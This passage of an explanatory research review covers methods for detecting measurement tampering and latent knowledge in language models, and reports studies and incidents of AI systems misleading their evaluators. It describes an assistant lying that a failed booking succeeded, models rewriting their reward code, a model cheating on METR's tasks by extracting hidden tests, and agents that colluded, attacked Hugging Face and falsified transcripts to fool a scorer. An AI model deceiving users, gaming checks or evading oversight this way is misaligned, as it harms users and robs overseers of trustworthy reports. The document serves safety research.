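These are stand-ins for tampering. The experimenters wrote the diamond programs from templates, and no AI system learned to falsify anything. In the stories, nobody carries out the plans. GPT-4 reads each one and judges both what the auditor would find and whether the system would really make its target, so the "true outcome" there is a language model's opinion.

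### How the detection methods work

Roger and colleagues first train a language model to predict the measurements. They then train a *probe*, a simple classifier whose inputs are the model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a text. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results.

The obvious approach is to train the probe on the trusted examples, where the outcomes are known, but "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements look good" fit those examples equally well. The second is especially easy for a probe to find because the model was trained to predict the measurements. The more elaborate methods are designed to steer the probe towards the outcome.

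The most successful method relies on tampering that only partly works. For example, if someone hacks only one of two cameras, the recordings won't match. The method has three steps.

1. Take the untrusted examples in which some measurements look good and others look bad. Something has probably interfered with the measurements in these cases.

2. Train a probe to tell these examples from the trusted ones, in which nothing interfered. Leave out the untrusted examples whose measurements all agree.

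3. Apply the probe to the untrusted examples in which every measurement looks good, and treat those that most resemble the inconsistent cases as probable fakes.

The method works if successful tampering looks like failed tampering inside the model. It uses no labelled examples of successful tampering, which matters because developers might not be able to recognise one.

*Probing after concept erasure* removes information about the measurements before training the probe. Suppose, in an invented example, that the model summarises each text in two numbers. The first is 1 if all the measurements look good and −1 if not, and the second is 1 if the diamond is there and −1 if not. Suppose also that one in five untrusted positives is fake, as in the diamond training data. The average untrusted positive is then (1, 0.6). If the negatives are all at (−1, −1), the difference between the averages is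 d = (2, 1.6). The method deletes everything that lies along this direction, replacing each pair of numbers z by

   z − (z · n) n,

where n is d scaled to length 1. What remains is a single number for each example:

| Example | Original numbers | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond there, measurements good | (1, 1) | 0.16 |
| Diamond gone, measurements bad | (−1, −1) | −0.16 |
| Diamond gone, measurements good | (1, −1) | −1.41 |

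The trusted set contains only the first two kinds of example. A probe trained on it learns that higher is better, so it gives fake positives the lowest scores, although its training data contained none. If there were no fakes among the untrusted positives, d would be (2, 2) and the first two rows would both become 0, leaving the probe nothing to learn. This agrees with Roger and colleagues' results when they varied the mixture in the diamond data. Erasure did better than the other methods when fakes were common relative to real positives, and the inconsistency probe stayed accurate across the whole range.

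Another method, the *dirtiness probe*, learns to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fakes will look the least like trusted examples. *Exclusion fine-tuning* instead retrains the model. It stops training the model's overall verdict on untrusted examples that look good, but continues to train its predictions of the individual measurements. This was meant to make the verdict stop depending on signs of tampering while still depending on the diamond. Exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.89 on the diamond data, but leaving out the untrusted positives without the continued training scored 0.90. The method therefore does fairly well, but the proposed explanation for why it works is probably wrong.

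### Results on the four datasets

Roger and colleagues also trained probes on the true outcomes of untrusted examples to find out how much information the models contain about those outcomes. The probes' performance sets a ceiling for methods that don't have those labels.

| Dataset | Best-performing methods | Comparison with the true-label ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond in a vault | Inconsistency probe (0.93), dirtiness probe (0.91) | At most 0.07 below for the inconsistency probe |
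| Generated stories | Inconsistency probe | Far below a nearly perfect ceiling |
| Text properties | Inconsistency probe | Clearly below |
| Function correctness | Simple baselines | Far below |

The paper describes the diamond result inconsistently. According to its results section, every method falls well short of the ceiling, but its summary table and discussion describe a near match. The inconsistency probe has an AUROC of about 0.93, and the maximum is 1, so it can be at most about 0.07 below the ceiling. It still ranks a fake above a real positive in about 7 percent of pairs.

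A user would also need a cut-off for deciding which examples to reject. Roger and colleagues showed how to estimate one without labels by treating the scores as a mixture of two bell curves, one for fakes and one for real positives. On the diamond data, they aimed to let through 5 percent of fakes and let through 3.8 percent with the inconsistency probe and 3.5 percent with the dirtiness probe.

In about half the programs that Roger and colleagues generated, the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have looked good even without it. They left these out of the diamond test because a diamond detector and a tampering detector would disagree about them, and either detector would remove the reward for tampering. The probe's score of 0.93 therefore doesn't show that it detects whether the diamond is safe. It could equally be responding to signs of tampering, in which case it would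 penalise a protector that kept the diamond safe but also added a decoy.

On the main version of the stories, probes trained only on trusted examples sometimes scored below 0.5, which means they ranked fakes above real positives. The inconsistency probe did better, but it failed on another version, in which Roger and colleagues added a note to each story stating whether the auditor's findings would conflict and whether there would be evidence of tampering. They think the probe learned to predict whether the auditor would find evidence, so a perfect forgery, which leaves none, would look clean. If so, even a probe of the model's internals tracked what the evaluator would observe.

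In the programming task, inconsistent measurements are poor evidence of anything unusual, because an ordinary bug can make a function fail some tests and pass others without any tampering. A model might also predict each result by checking only the lines that the test uses, without working out whether the whole function is correct. The model in this experiment had trouble even predicting the test results, so its failure may be weak evidence about models that program better.

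Roger and colleagues also used fixed datasets and never trained a system to evade the probe, so they couldn't test whether the results would hold if a policy earned more reward when neither the probe nor the evaluator detected a problem.

### Models trained to answer wrongly for Bob

In the diamond experiment, the researchers could not be sure that the model represented the outcome. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made sure that their models could give the right answer by training them to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in a question. When the name was "Bob", they trained the models to follow a faulty rule. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They wrote 12 such datasets and trained eight language models separately on each, which gave 96 "quirky" models.

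They then trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. As in the vault example, the training data fit two hypotheses. A probe could be detecting the correct answer or predicting the model's output, because the two are the same on Alice's questions. On Bob's questions the model repeats his mistakes, so only a probe that detects the correct answer will still be right when Bob is wrong.

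Which of these happened depended on which layer of the network the probe read. A language model processes text through a series of layers. Probes on the middle layers usually kept to the correct answers, but some on later layers, nearer the output, switched to Bob's. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe beat chance on Alice's questions by nearly as much as the best layer's probe did. Choosing a layer this way doesn't require knowing the correct answers to Bob's questions.

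The best probe used *contrast pairs*, comparing the model's activations after adding "true" to a question with those after adding "false". In contexts where the model gave untruthful answers, this probe recovered 89 percent of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. The lower end of that gap is the performance of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, and the upper end is that of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts.

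A more demanding test used only Alice's easiest questions for training and Bob's hardest for testing. The floor was an AUROC of 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87. The best probe averaged 0.79, recovering 75 percent of the gap. Results varied widely by task, and the same method recovered 92 percent of the gap for judging whether a review was positive, 49 percent for subtraction and 40 percent for science questions.

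The missing part seems to come from training the probe on easy questions, which finds the right direction only imperfectly. The model's internals still contained the right answers, since a probe that Mallen and colleagues trained with correct labels on Bob's questions did almost as well as one trained on Alice's.

Methods without labels did worse. *Contrast-consistent search* looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to 1. When it searched only Alice's easy questions, it recovered 54 percent of the gap on Bob's hard ones. Because it needs no labels, it can also search Bob's questions, but when it searched all the questions, recovery fell to 15 percent. Its results also depended heavily on wording. When Mallen and colleagues varied the phrasing of the questions for one model, Mistral 7B, its recovery fell from 67 percent to about zero, while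 the best labelled method fell only from 87 to 83 percent.

### Detecting that something is different

*Anomaly detection* is more modest than using a probe to recover the answer. It aims only to flag cases where the model seems to have reached its answer in an unusual way. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) suggests using examples without tampering to find the normal reason why predicted observations look as though the diamond stayed in the vault, then testing whether the same reason applies to a new example.

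"The same reason" is hard to define precisely. According to *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, there is no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism, and finding one may be the largest part of the problem. In practice, researchers use statistical distance instead. Mallen and colleagues recorded the outputs of the probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, fitted a bell-shaped distribution to them, and measured how far the outputs for each new question fell from its centre. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95. EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, reported an AUROC close to 0.99 for datasets where the models had learned Bob's rule well.

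Part of this success came from the names. Every question in the trusted data mentioned Alice, so a detector could do well just by flagging questions that didn't. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made the task harder by using 16 names for characters who answer correctly and 16 for characters who follow the faulty rule. The trusted examples used only four of the correct characters, and the test used names not in those examples.

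The new names lowered detection scores for Mistral 7B on most tasks, often by a lot. The distance measure now averaged 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for the newer Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors still did very well on arithmetic. But on questions about whether a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants, the detectors averaged 0.91 for Mistral and 0.49 for Llama, even though Llama had learned to answer these questions differently for the two kinds of character. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked for both models on all tasks.

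More elaborate detectors didn't help much. Most of those based on activations succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between their scores. Detectors that estimated how much each part of the network affected the answer were more independent of these, but simply combining the two kinds didn't improve the results.

A faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, so the two kinds of character sometimes agree. Johnston and colleagues scored those questions separately, and for one of the better Mistral detectors, the AUROC was 0.84 where the characters agreed and 0.81 where they disagreed. So the detector responded to which character the model was imitating, whether or not the answer was false. This is different from tracking the outcome, but it could be a useful warning, since a method that is right by luck may be wrong next time.

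Newer methods compare how a model behaves on different inputs instead of where its activations fall. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, sample variations of the model's parameters and measure how strongly its behaviour on a new input is linked to its behaviour on a small trusted set. The link should be weak if the two behaviours depend on different parts of the model. They tested this mainly on *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and sets off with a trigger. On a benchmark of backdoored image classifiers, the method had an average effectiveness rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best. This improves on the earlier distance measures, but success on backdoors doesn't show that the method can detect falsified measurements.

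### Why planted errors are easier to find

Bob's errors differ from those a model might learn from fallible raters. A name in the prompt triggers them, and the same model is trained to answer the same kinds of question correctly when the name is different. That training encourages the network to keep calculating the right answer, and it gives researchers a clean set of examples for comparison. Johnston and colleagues often saw the models learn to answer correctly before they learned to treat Bob's questions differently, which suggests that the faulty rule was added later.

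Suppose instead that raters approve every program with a clean log, and a model learns to produce clean logs. No name marks the cases where it hides a failure. The model may use the same procedure for every program, including the easy ones in the trusted set, so an anomaly detector would not flag the bad cases. It might also never need to compute whether the program runs, in which case there would be no hidden knowledge to extract.

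The amount of training matters too. Mallen and colleagues made most of their models by training a small set of added weights. When they updated all the weights instead, the share of the gap that the best probe recovered fell from 76 to 69 percent. Both figures come from short training runs on simple questions, so we can't tell from them how readable the truth would be after long training that rewarded something else.

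Researchers have since made models with less obvious quirks. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with implanted behaviours such as excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalties. Asking the models about these behaviours doesn't reveal them, so investigators need other tools, which the benchmark compares. Finding the behaviours is closer to a real investigation than looking for Bob, because the investigator doesn't begin with examples labelled normal. But the researchers still chose and implanted the behaviours.

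### Truth, or what people would say

A probe that ignores the model's output might still fail to find the truth. Like the human simulator, it might give the answer a well-informed person would give, and training on easy questions can't rule this out.

The quirky models can't settle this, because Mallen and colleagues needed questions with known answers to check the probes. Even on their hardest questions, the true answer was still the one a knowledgeable person would give. Their results are good evidence that the probes didn't follow Bob's rule or the model's output, but they aren't evidence about questions that nobody can answer or that experts get wrong.

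Requiring logical consistency doesn't help either. Someone who believes the diamond is safe will also deny that it is missing, so a probe for human opinion can satisfy the same rule about negations as a probe for truth.

One response is to use models in which human opinion is less prominent. Roger and colleagues thought that asking a capable chatbot whether the diamond was still there would, in hard cases, probably elicit what people would think. They instead trained small models to predict measurements, so that the models' knowledge of the outcome wouldn't come from imitating people's answers. This makes a probe less likely to find human opinion but more likely to find the measurements, which become its easiest target.

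Mallen and colleagues reply that a probe can be useful without being more accurate than people, as long as it makes different mistakes. If a reviewer and a probe each miss 10 percent of faulty programs and their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent will get past both. If the probe simulates the reviewer, it will miss the same programs, and 10 percent will still get through. Researchers can test this objection on tasks with known answers by counting how often the probe and the reviewer miss the same faulty programs. The result might not carry over to tasks that are too hard to check.

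There is also some evidence that a model doesn't represent all falsehoods in the same way. Johnston and colleagues trained a probe to separate common misconceptions from correct statements, then used it to look for the faulty characters. It averaged only 0.64 for Mistral. If the model had a single direction for "false", the probe should have done better. This evidence is weak, though, because the probe had to identify the character and not the wrong answer.

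### Whether there is a stable belief to find

All these methods assume that a model has something like a settled view of the outcome. If it effectively made up a new view for each prompt, a probe trained on one kind of question would have nothing to detect in another. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this assumption without looking inside the models. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the deduction game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result.

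Smolin and Wilder asked 16 questions about each case. Some called for a probability, and others for a decision, such as whether to order a test or accept a bet. A model that gives an event a 60 percent probability but refuses a bet on it at two to one seems not to have a consistent view, since accepting would gain an average of 0.8 for every 1 staked. The researchers inferred a single number for each case from some of the answers, treated it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers.

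When the most capable models answered the same question about two different cases, the inferred belief predicted which answer would be higher roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time. Allowing two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable. The beliefs also changed as a model reasoned about a case, so a probe might get a different result at the start of the reasoning than at the end.

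This makes it more reasonable to look for a belief inside a capable model, but it doesn't establish what the belief is about. A model that always gave an expert's opinion would be just as consistent. Smolin and Wilder checked whether the answers contained information about the true outcome that the inferred belief didn't explain, and they found little for capable models. But the models in these tests had no reason to hide what they knew, and a system that gave consistently misleading answers could look just as coherent from the outside.

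## What trained systems did when their evaluators could be misled

Smolin and Wilder's models had nothing to gain by misleading anyone, but a system in training can gain a great deal from an evaluator's mistake. Researchers have studied how systems behave in that situation with human raters, simulated users and automated scorers. A large group of OpenAI's agents provided an unplanned case in July 2026.

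### Raters with a few minutes to decide

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trained two small language models on tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (34 on average).

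People then judged outputs from before and after the training, on 250 questions for each task. They had three minutes to judge an answer to a reading question and ten to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. Correct judgements earned them more money. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, so hardly anyone could have read a whole passage in time.

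For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a third. Instead, they found that raters checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each, and rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between raters and only 0.49 between true correctness and the raters' verdicts.

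| Before and after RLHF | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups, so the extra approval is a case of what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. With the task-specific reward, the raters were wrong more than half the time after training. They tried at least as hard on the programs written after training, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

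The raters' comments give some idea of what changed. The reading model had always invented evidence, but after training its inventions were more convincing, and its arguments no longer switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The programs became harder to read. One passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent and had an error that was easy to find.

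Wen and colleagues also ran the training with true correctness as the reward. The models then became more accurate and, when wrong, misled raters far less often, which suggests the flawed rewards caused the effect.

### What the models could have known

A later replication, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts serious doubt on the reading results. It examined the code and found that the training had cut each passage to its first few hundred tokens. GPT-4o checked the shortened passages and judged that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models scored each argument without the passage, using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself.

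So the model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the original training, the resulting models each gave one letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

The researchers then repeated the training with the general reward, using a newer model that could take in the whole passage. They asked it to reason before answering and showed the passage to the reward model too. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original. When they kept the new model but cut the passages again, accuracy hardly rose above chance. But it didn't fall as the reward increased, which it had done in the original, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation for that fall.

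Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check long documents either. Leaving information out for that reason is reasonable, but as the critics point out, the paper doesn't mention doing so and presents the set-up as ordinary practice. The critics' evidence is also partial, because they re-ran only one of the three set-ups and had no human raters. For the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem statements had been cut short and that a 384-token limit on each program may have encouraged dense code, but they didn't repeat the training.

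The reading task shows that a model will become more persuasive when only persuasion can raise its score. It therefore can't show whether the model would choose a convincing answer over a right one. The corrected run doesn't show that the model learned to value correctness either, because everyone had access to the passage, so a right answer was probably also the easiest to argue for.

The programming result is more reliable, since most of the problem statements were complete. However, its simplest explanation is that training rewarded programs that work on easy inputs, and the model learned to write them. Such programs also pass a rater's tests if those tests are easy. A model that aimed to get past the rater would write the same programs. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could tell the model before some problems that the full set of tests would decide its score. Only a model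 with that aim would change how it worked. Comparing programs from before and after training can't show which explanation is right.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the incorrect programs by probing the model's internals. The method they used had detected flawed code from a deliberately backdoored model with an AUROC of 0.993, but it did little better than guessing on their model. This supports the suspicion that planted errors are unusually easy to detect, unless the method failed because the model never worked out whether its programs were correct.

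### Users who couldn't see the booking fail

Developers can also train models on the reactions of ordinary users, such as a thumbs up or down. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that this has already led to misleading behaviour in real products. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had earlier studied the problem, starting with a version of Llama 3 that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the model's replies. Training made the well-rated replies more likely, and the cycle repeated with new conversations.

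In one group of conversations, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the assistant's booking tool returned an error. The user couldn't see the tool and tended to give a bad rating when the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through. It also learned to talk the user out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York, and to ask for more details as if it had never tried to book. A rating collected after the user turned up at the airport would have penalized the lie, which is the idea behind hindsight feedback.

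No reply could produce a ticket, so this experiment can't show whether the assistant would give up a real booking for a good rating. Only one of its three replies falsely says that the ticket exists, but all three keep the failure out of the conversation until the user has rated it. A general tendency to avoid bad ratings would explain all three replies, whereas a habit of announcing success would explain only the false claim. However, trial and error could also have reinforced three separate habits.

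In another experiment, users described something harmful that they wanted to do, such as taking drugs, and only some of them rewarded the assistant for encouraging them. Their background descriptions hinted at whether they were independent or were gullible and dependent on the assistant. Even when only 2 percent of users were gullible, the assistant learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice, so it had learned to tell evaluators apart and not only to be more agreeable.

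A language model was instructed to write backgrounds that implied these traits, so the cues were probably clearer than they would be in real life. The result still matters for testing because the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original, and sometimes better, on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

When Williams and colleagues gave the trained models a private space to reason in, the reasoning occasionally looked like deliberate manipulation. Much more often it consisted of reasons why the rewarded action was right, although the training hadn't involved any written reasoning. A system's own account of its motives may therefore be a justification for what training had already taught it to do.

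### Rewards that a program hands out

A language model with access to files can sometimes also mislead programs that check its results, by changing what they check. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks whose rewards were deliberately easy to exploit. In one task, the model earned a high reward for both telling the user what they wanted to hear and secretly altering a file to make the answer appear true. In a small share of later trials, models trained on these tasks rewrote the code that calculated their reward.

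Wen and colleagues object that these rewards were flawed by design and steered the model towards known kinds of misbehaviour. The experiment therefore can't show how often ordinary training leads to tampering. But it does show that what the model learned wasn't limited to one method, because altering a file and rewriting the reward code have little in common except their effect on the score.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a setting closer to ordinary practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They used programming tasks from the company's real training, but first made sure the model knew ways to cheat on them. The model learned to cheat and also became more likely to deceive and to attempt sabotage in situations unrelated to those tasks. When the training prompts described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but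 most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

In the last result, the tasks and the reward were the same in both cases, and the model cheated in both, yet it behaved differently elsewhere. This suggests that what a system learns to pursue by exploiting a reward depends partly on what the exploit meant in the context where the system learned it.

### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

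By mid-2026, models were cheating often enough to spoil a well-known measure of their abilities. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time.

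METR counted as cheating any attempt that exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

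| How METR counts attempts that cheated | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures, its usual method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do a task it may have been able to do honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do.

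When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the long tasks, so every attempt at those must have involved cheating. This fits the idea that Sol cheats when a task is too hard for it, but Sol may instead cheat because it prefers the easier route, which would save the most effort on long tasks. Running the same tasks with the loopholes closed would help to distinguish these explanations, because if Sol then solved them, it had been able to do the work without cheating.

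Cheating of this kind doesn't always show indifference to the outcome. A programmer who looks at the hidden tests might use them to learn what the program should do and then write it properly. Extracting the expected answer is harder to excuse because it replaces the work.

R&D World reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 acknowledges cases of cheating and of invented research results. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was fairly open and that OpenAI had noticed it. It would worry more about a later model with far fewer detected incidents, because that model might have learned to avoid detection instead of stopping its cheating. The count includes only what observers detect, so training that lowers it could produce either result. METR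 did this work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed and approved the published account.

### Agents that already had the answer

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer security skills. In each task, an agent has to use one specified flaw in a program to get a hidden piece of data. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible because the program can't be exploited through the specified flaw. Many agents, most of them with impossible tasks, began looking for ways to cheat and found a means of messaging each other that OpenAI hadn't intended. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

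METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which three investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts, concluded that the agents had apparently broken in mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Early coverage in The Decoder, based on OpenAI's first account, had said they did it to steal solutions to the benchmark.

The agents no longer needed the solutions. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, they had worked out within four hours how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any agent could calculate its own. But they had also read the paper describing the benchmark, and concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way.

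They were mistaken, since OpenAI hadn't included such a check. As far as METR could tell, an agent that just submitted the calculated flag would have passed. The mistake makes the episode unusually informative because it helps distinguish between several goals an agent might have had.

| What the agent might be pursuing | What it would do once it could calculate the flag |
| --- | --- |
| The exploit that the user asked for | Go on looking for a real exploit, or report that there isn't one |
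| The flag itself | Submit it and stop |
| A pass from the scorer, as the agent understood the scorer | Make the flag look properly obtained |

Before the attack on Hugging Face began, most of the messages were about making a cheat look legitimate, though some agents kept working on real solutions. Agents tried to replace the target program with one they could exploit through the specified flaw, interfere with the scoring, and falsify the record of their actions. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of METR's set, contained outputs that agents had faked, apparently all as small tests of the technique.

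The robot hand in front of the camera did not need a theory of the person watching, but these agents wrote down a detailed theory of their evaluator and acted on it. Because the theory was wrong, their behaviour followed it rather than the way the scorer actually worked. "Theory" here means only what the agents wrote in their reasoning and then acted on.

METR also sorted the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several.

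| Reason for joining | Agents, of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what might turn up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of them, and solutions or other agents' records were the main reason for about 30. The two reasons were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want old records to see how the scorer had judged them.

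The counts may be unreliable because GPT-5.6 Sol did the sorting and METR had no time to check it closely. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of Sol, and METR found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The agents' stated reasons may also be after-the-fact justifications, like those Williams and colleagues found. The agents' actions are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion, since an agent that wanted only a flag had no reason to falsify a transcript.

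METR found only rare and weak signs that the agents intended to deceive people, although they often reasoned about getting past automated security checks. The clearest sign was a misleading description attached to a malicious change in someone else's code. The agents also didn't keep their plans to cheat out of their written reasoning, where a scorer with the full transcript would have seen them. METR suggests that this may come from training, because OpenAI tries not to reward or punish what models write in their reasoning. If so, the agents were careful only with the parts of the record that had affected their scores in the past.

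### Telling the explanations apart

Ambiguous instructions explain little of what happened in July. The instructions stated that an agent must use the specified flaw and would fail if it did anything else. METR found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of its task, and many wrote that it was not. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But the agents also received requests and assignments from each other, which some may have treated as instructions. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to cooperate with other agents in certain cases.

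Ambiguous instructions may still explain Sol's cheating on programming tasks. METR thinks that a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats, though this is a judgement rather than a measured effect. Giving Sol the same tasks with and without an explicit ban on each loophole would measure it. If the ban stopped the cheating, the cause was probably ambiguity about what counted as a legitimate solution.

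Difficulty clearly affected when the cheating began, since most of the agents that started it had tasks that nobody could complete, but it doesn't explain what they did next. The agents held back from submitting the calculated flag because of what they expected the scorer to do, and spent days on methods adapted to that expectation. If hard tasks had merely set off a habit, such as getting the flag by any available route, the agents would have submitted it. A habit flexible enough to explain their behavior would amount to "find out what the scorer checks and satisfy it", which is very close to having the score as a goal.

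A fair test would give the same agents solvable tasks and leave the loopholes open. Honest work would mean that they resort to cheating when they are stuck, while continued cheating would mean that they prefer a pass to a real solution even when they could achieve either.

It is harder to say whether the agents wanted a pass for its own sake. Some risked their own chance of passing to run experiments that would teach the others something useful, so they seem to have cared about more than their own score. But many of these volunteers had already seen a calculated flag and thought this alone would disqualify them. One that still had a large budget hesitated, then agreed because it thought its own prospects were perhaps near zero anyway. Another cancelled its experiment after estimating that the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit. Most of this fits agents that put their own score first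 and helped others once they thought it was lost.

Agents also shared discoveries freely when it didn't help with their own task, and some wrote that they wanted to help their peers. Helping could be an aim in itself, or a result of the training in cooperation. None of the reasons in METR's list is that passing would serve a later purpose, such as influencing the agent's own future training. This is only weak evidence that agents had no such purpose, since they don't necessarily write down everything that affects what they do.

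An experimenter could test this by telling some agents that nobody will record or use the score. Agents that want to pass only for what passing brings them should then stop trying to fool the scorer. Agents that want the pass itself should keep trying, but so should agents acting from a general habit. To tell these two apart, the experiment would also need a version with no scorer. The dispute over whether trained agents seek reward depends on comparisons like these.

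About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated. METR couldn't use the model, and OpenAI stated that its own researchers couldn't either. The investigation's agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, and OpenAI withheld some details of that training from the published report. METR has asked AI companies to systematically record such incidents and, as The Decoder reports, to have the most serious ones examined for the motives behind them and the training that produced those motives.

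## Training methods meant to tie the reward to the outcome

The agents that attacked Hugging Face adapted their work to what they expected a scorer to check. Researchers have tried several ways to make the training signal depend more on what happened. Belief-aware reward learning corrects for what a rater couldn't see, but it needs an accurate model of the rater's beliefs. Other methods change when people give feedback, which actions they judge, how many of their judgements are well informed, or what developers tell the system about its raters.

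### Feedback after the consequences

Developers could ask users for a rating only once the users know how things turned out, but waiting is slow and lets real people suffer the consequences. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate the consequences instead.

In the main experiment, a chatbot advises a shopper who is choosing among three products. Only the chatbot can see a table of the products' features. Training has three steps.

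1. A language model playing the shopper talks to the chatbot, then buys one of the products or none.

2. A second model, the simulator, works out what happens next, such as whether the television has the 8K resolution that the shopper needed.

3. The simulated shopper compares two such episodes, now knowing how each turned out, and training makes the chatbot's behaviour in the preferred one more likely.

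Liang and colleagues measured true utility separately. Buying an unsuitable product scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0. Buying a suitable one scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B, a small language model.

| Feedback in training | Satisfaction rating (−1 to 1) | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
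| Immediately after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After consequences simulated by a model ten times larger | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After consequences simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Liang and colleagues also tested a newer model with 200 human participants. Right after the conversation, they rated the two versions almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for immediate feedback and 3.69 for hindsight. After buyers learned whether their purchases met the requirement, the rating fell to 2.65 for immediate feedback and was 3.71 for hindsight. The regret rate, measured by how many buyers chose to return the item, was 64 percent with immediate feedback and 23 percent with hindsight.

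Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even with an inaccurate simulator. The simulator doesn't take the conversation as input, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by describing a product more favourably. This removes the reward for raising false hopes, but the simulator still scores a choice that the chatbot influenced. If it wrongly treats any television with no listed resolution as 8K, a chatbot would score well by steering shoppers towards those televisions. The smaller simulator did well on a task where a table of features determines the outcome, which is much easier than predicting whether a software update will lose someone's data next year.

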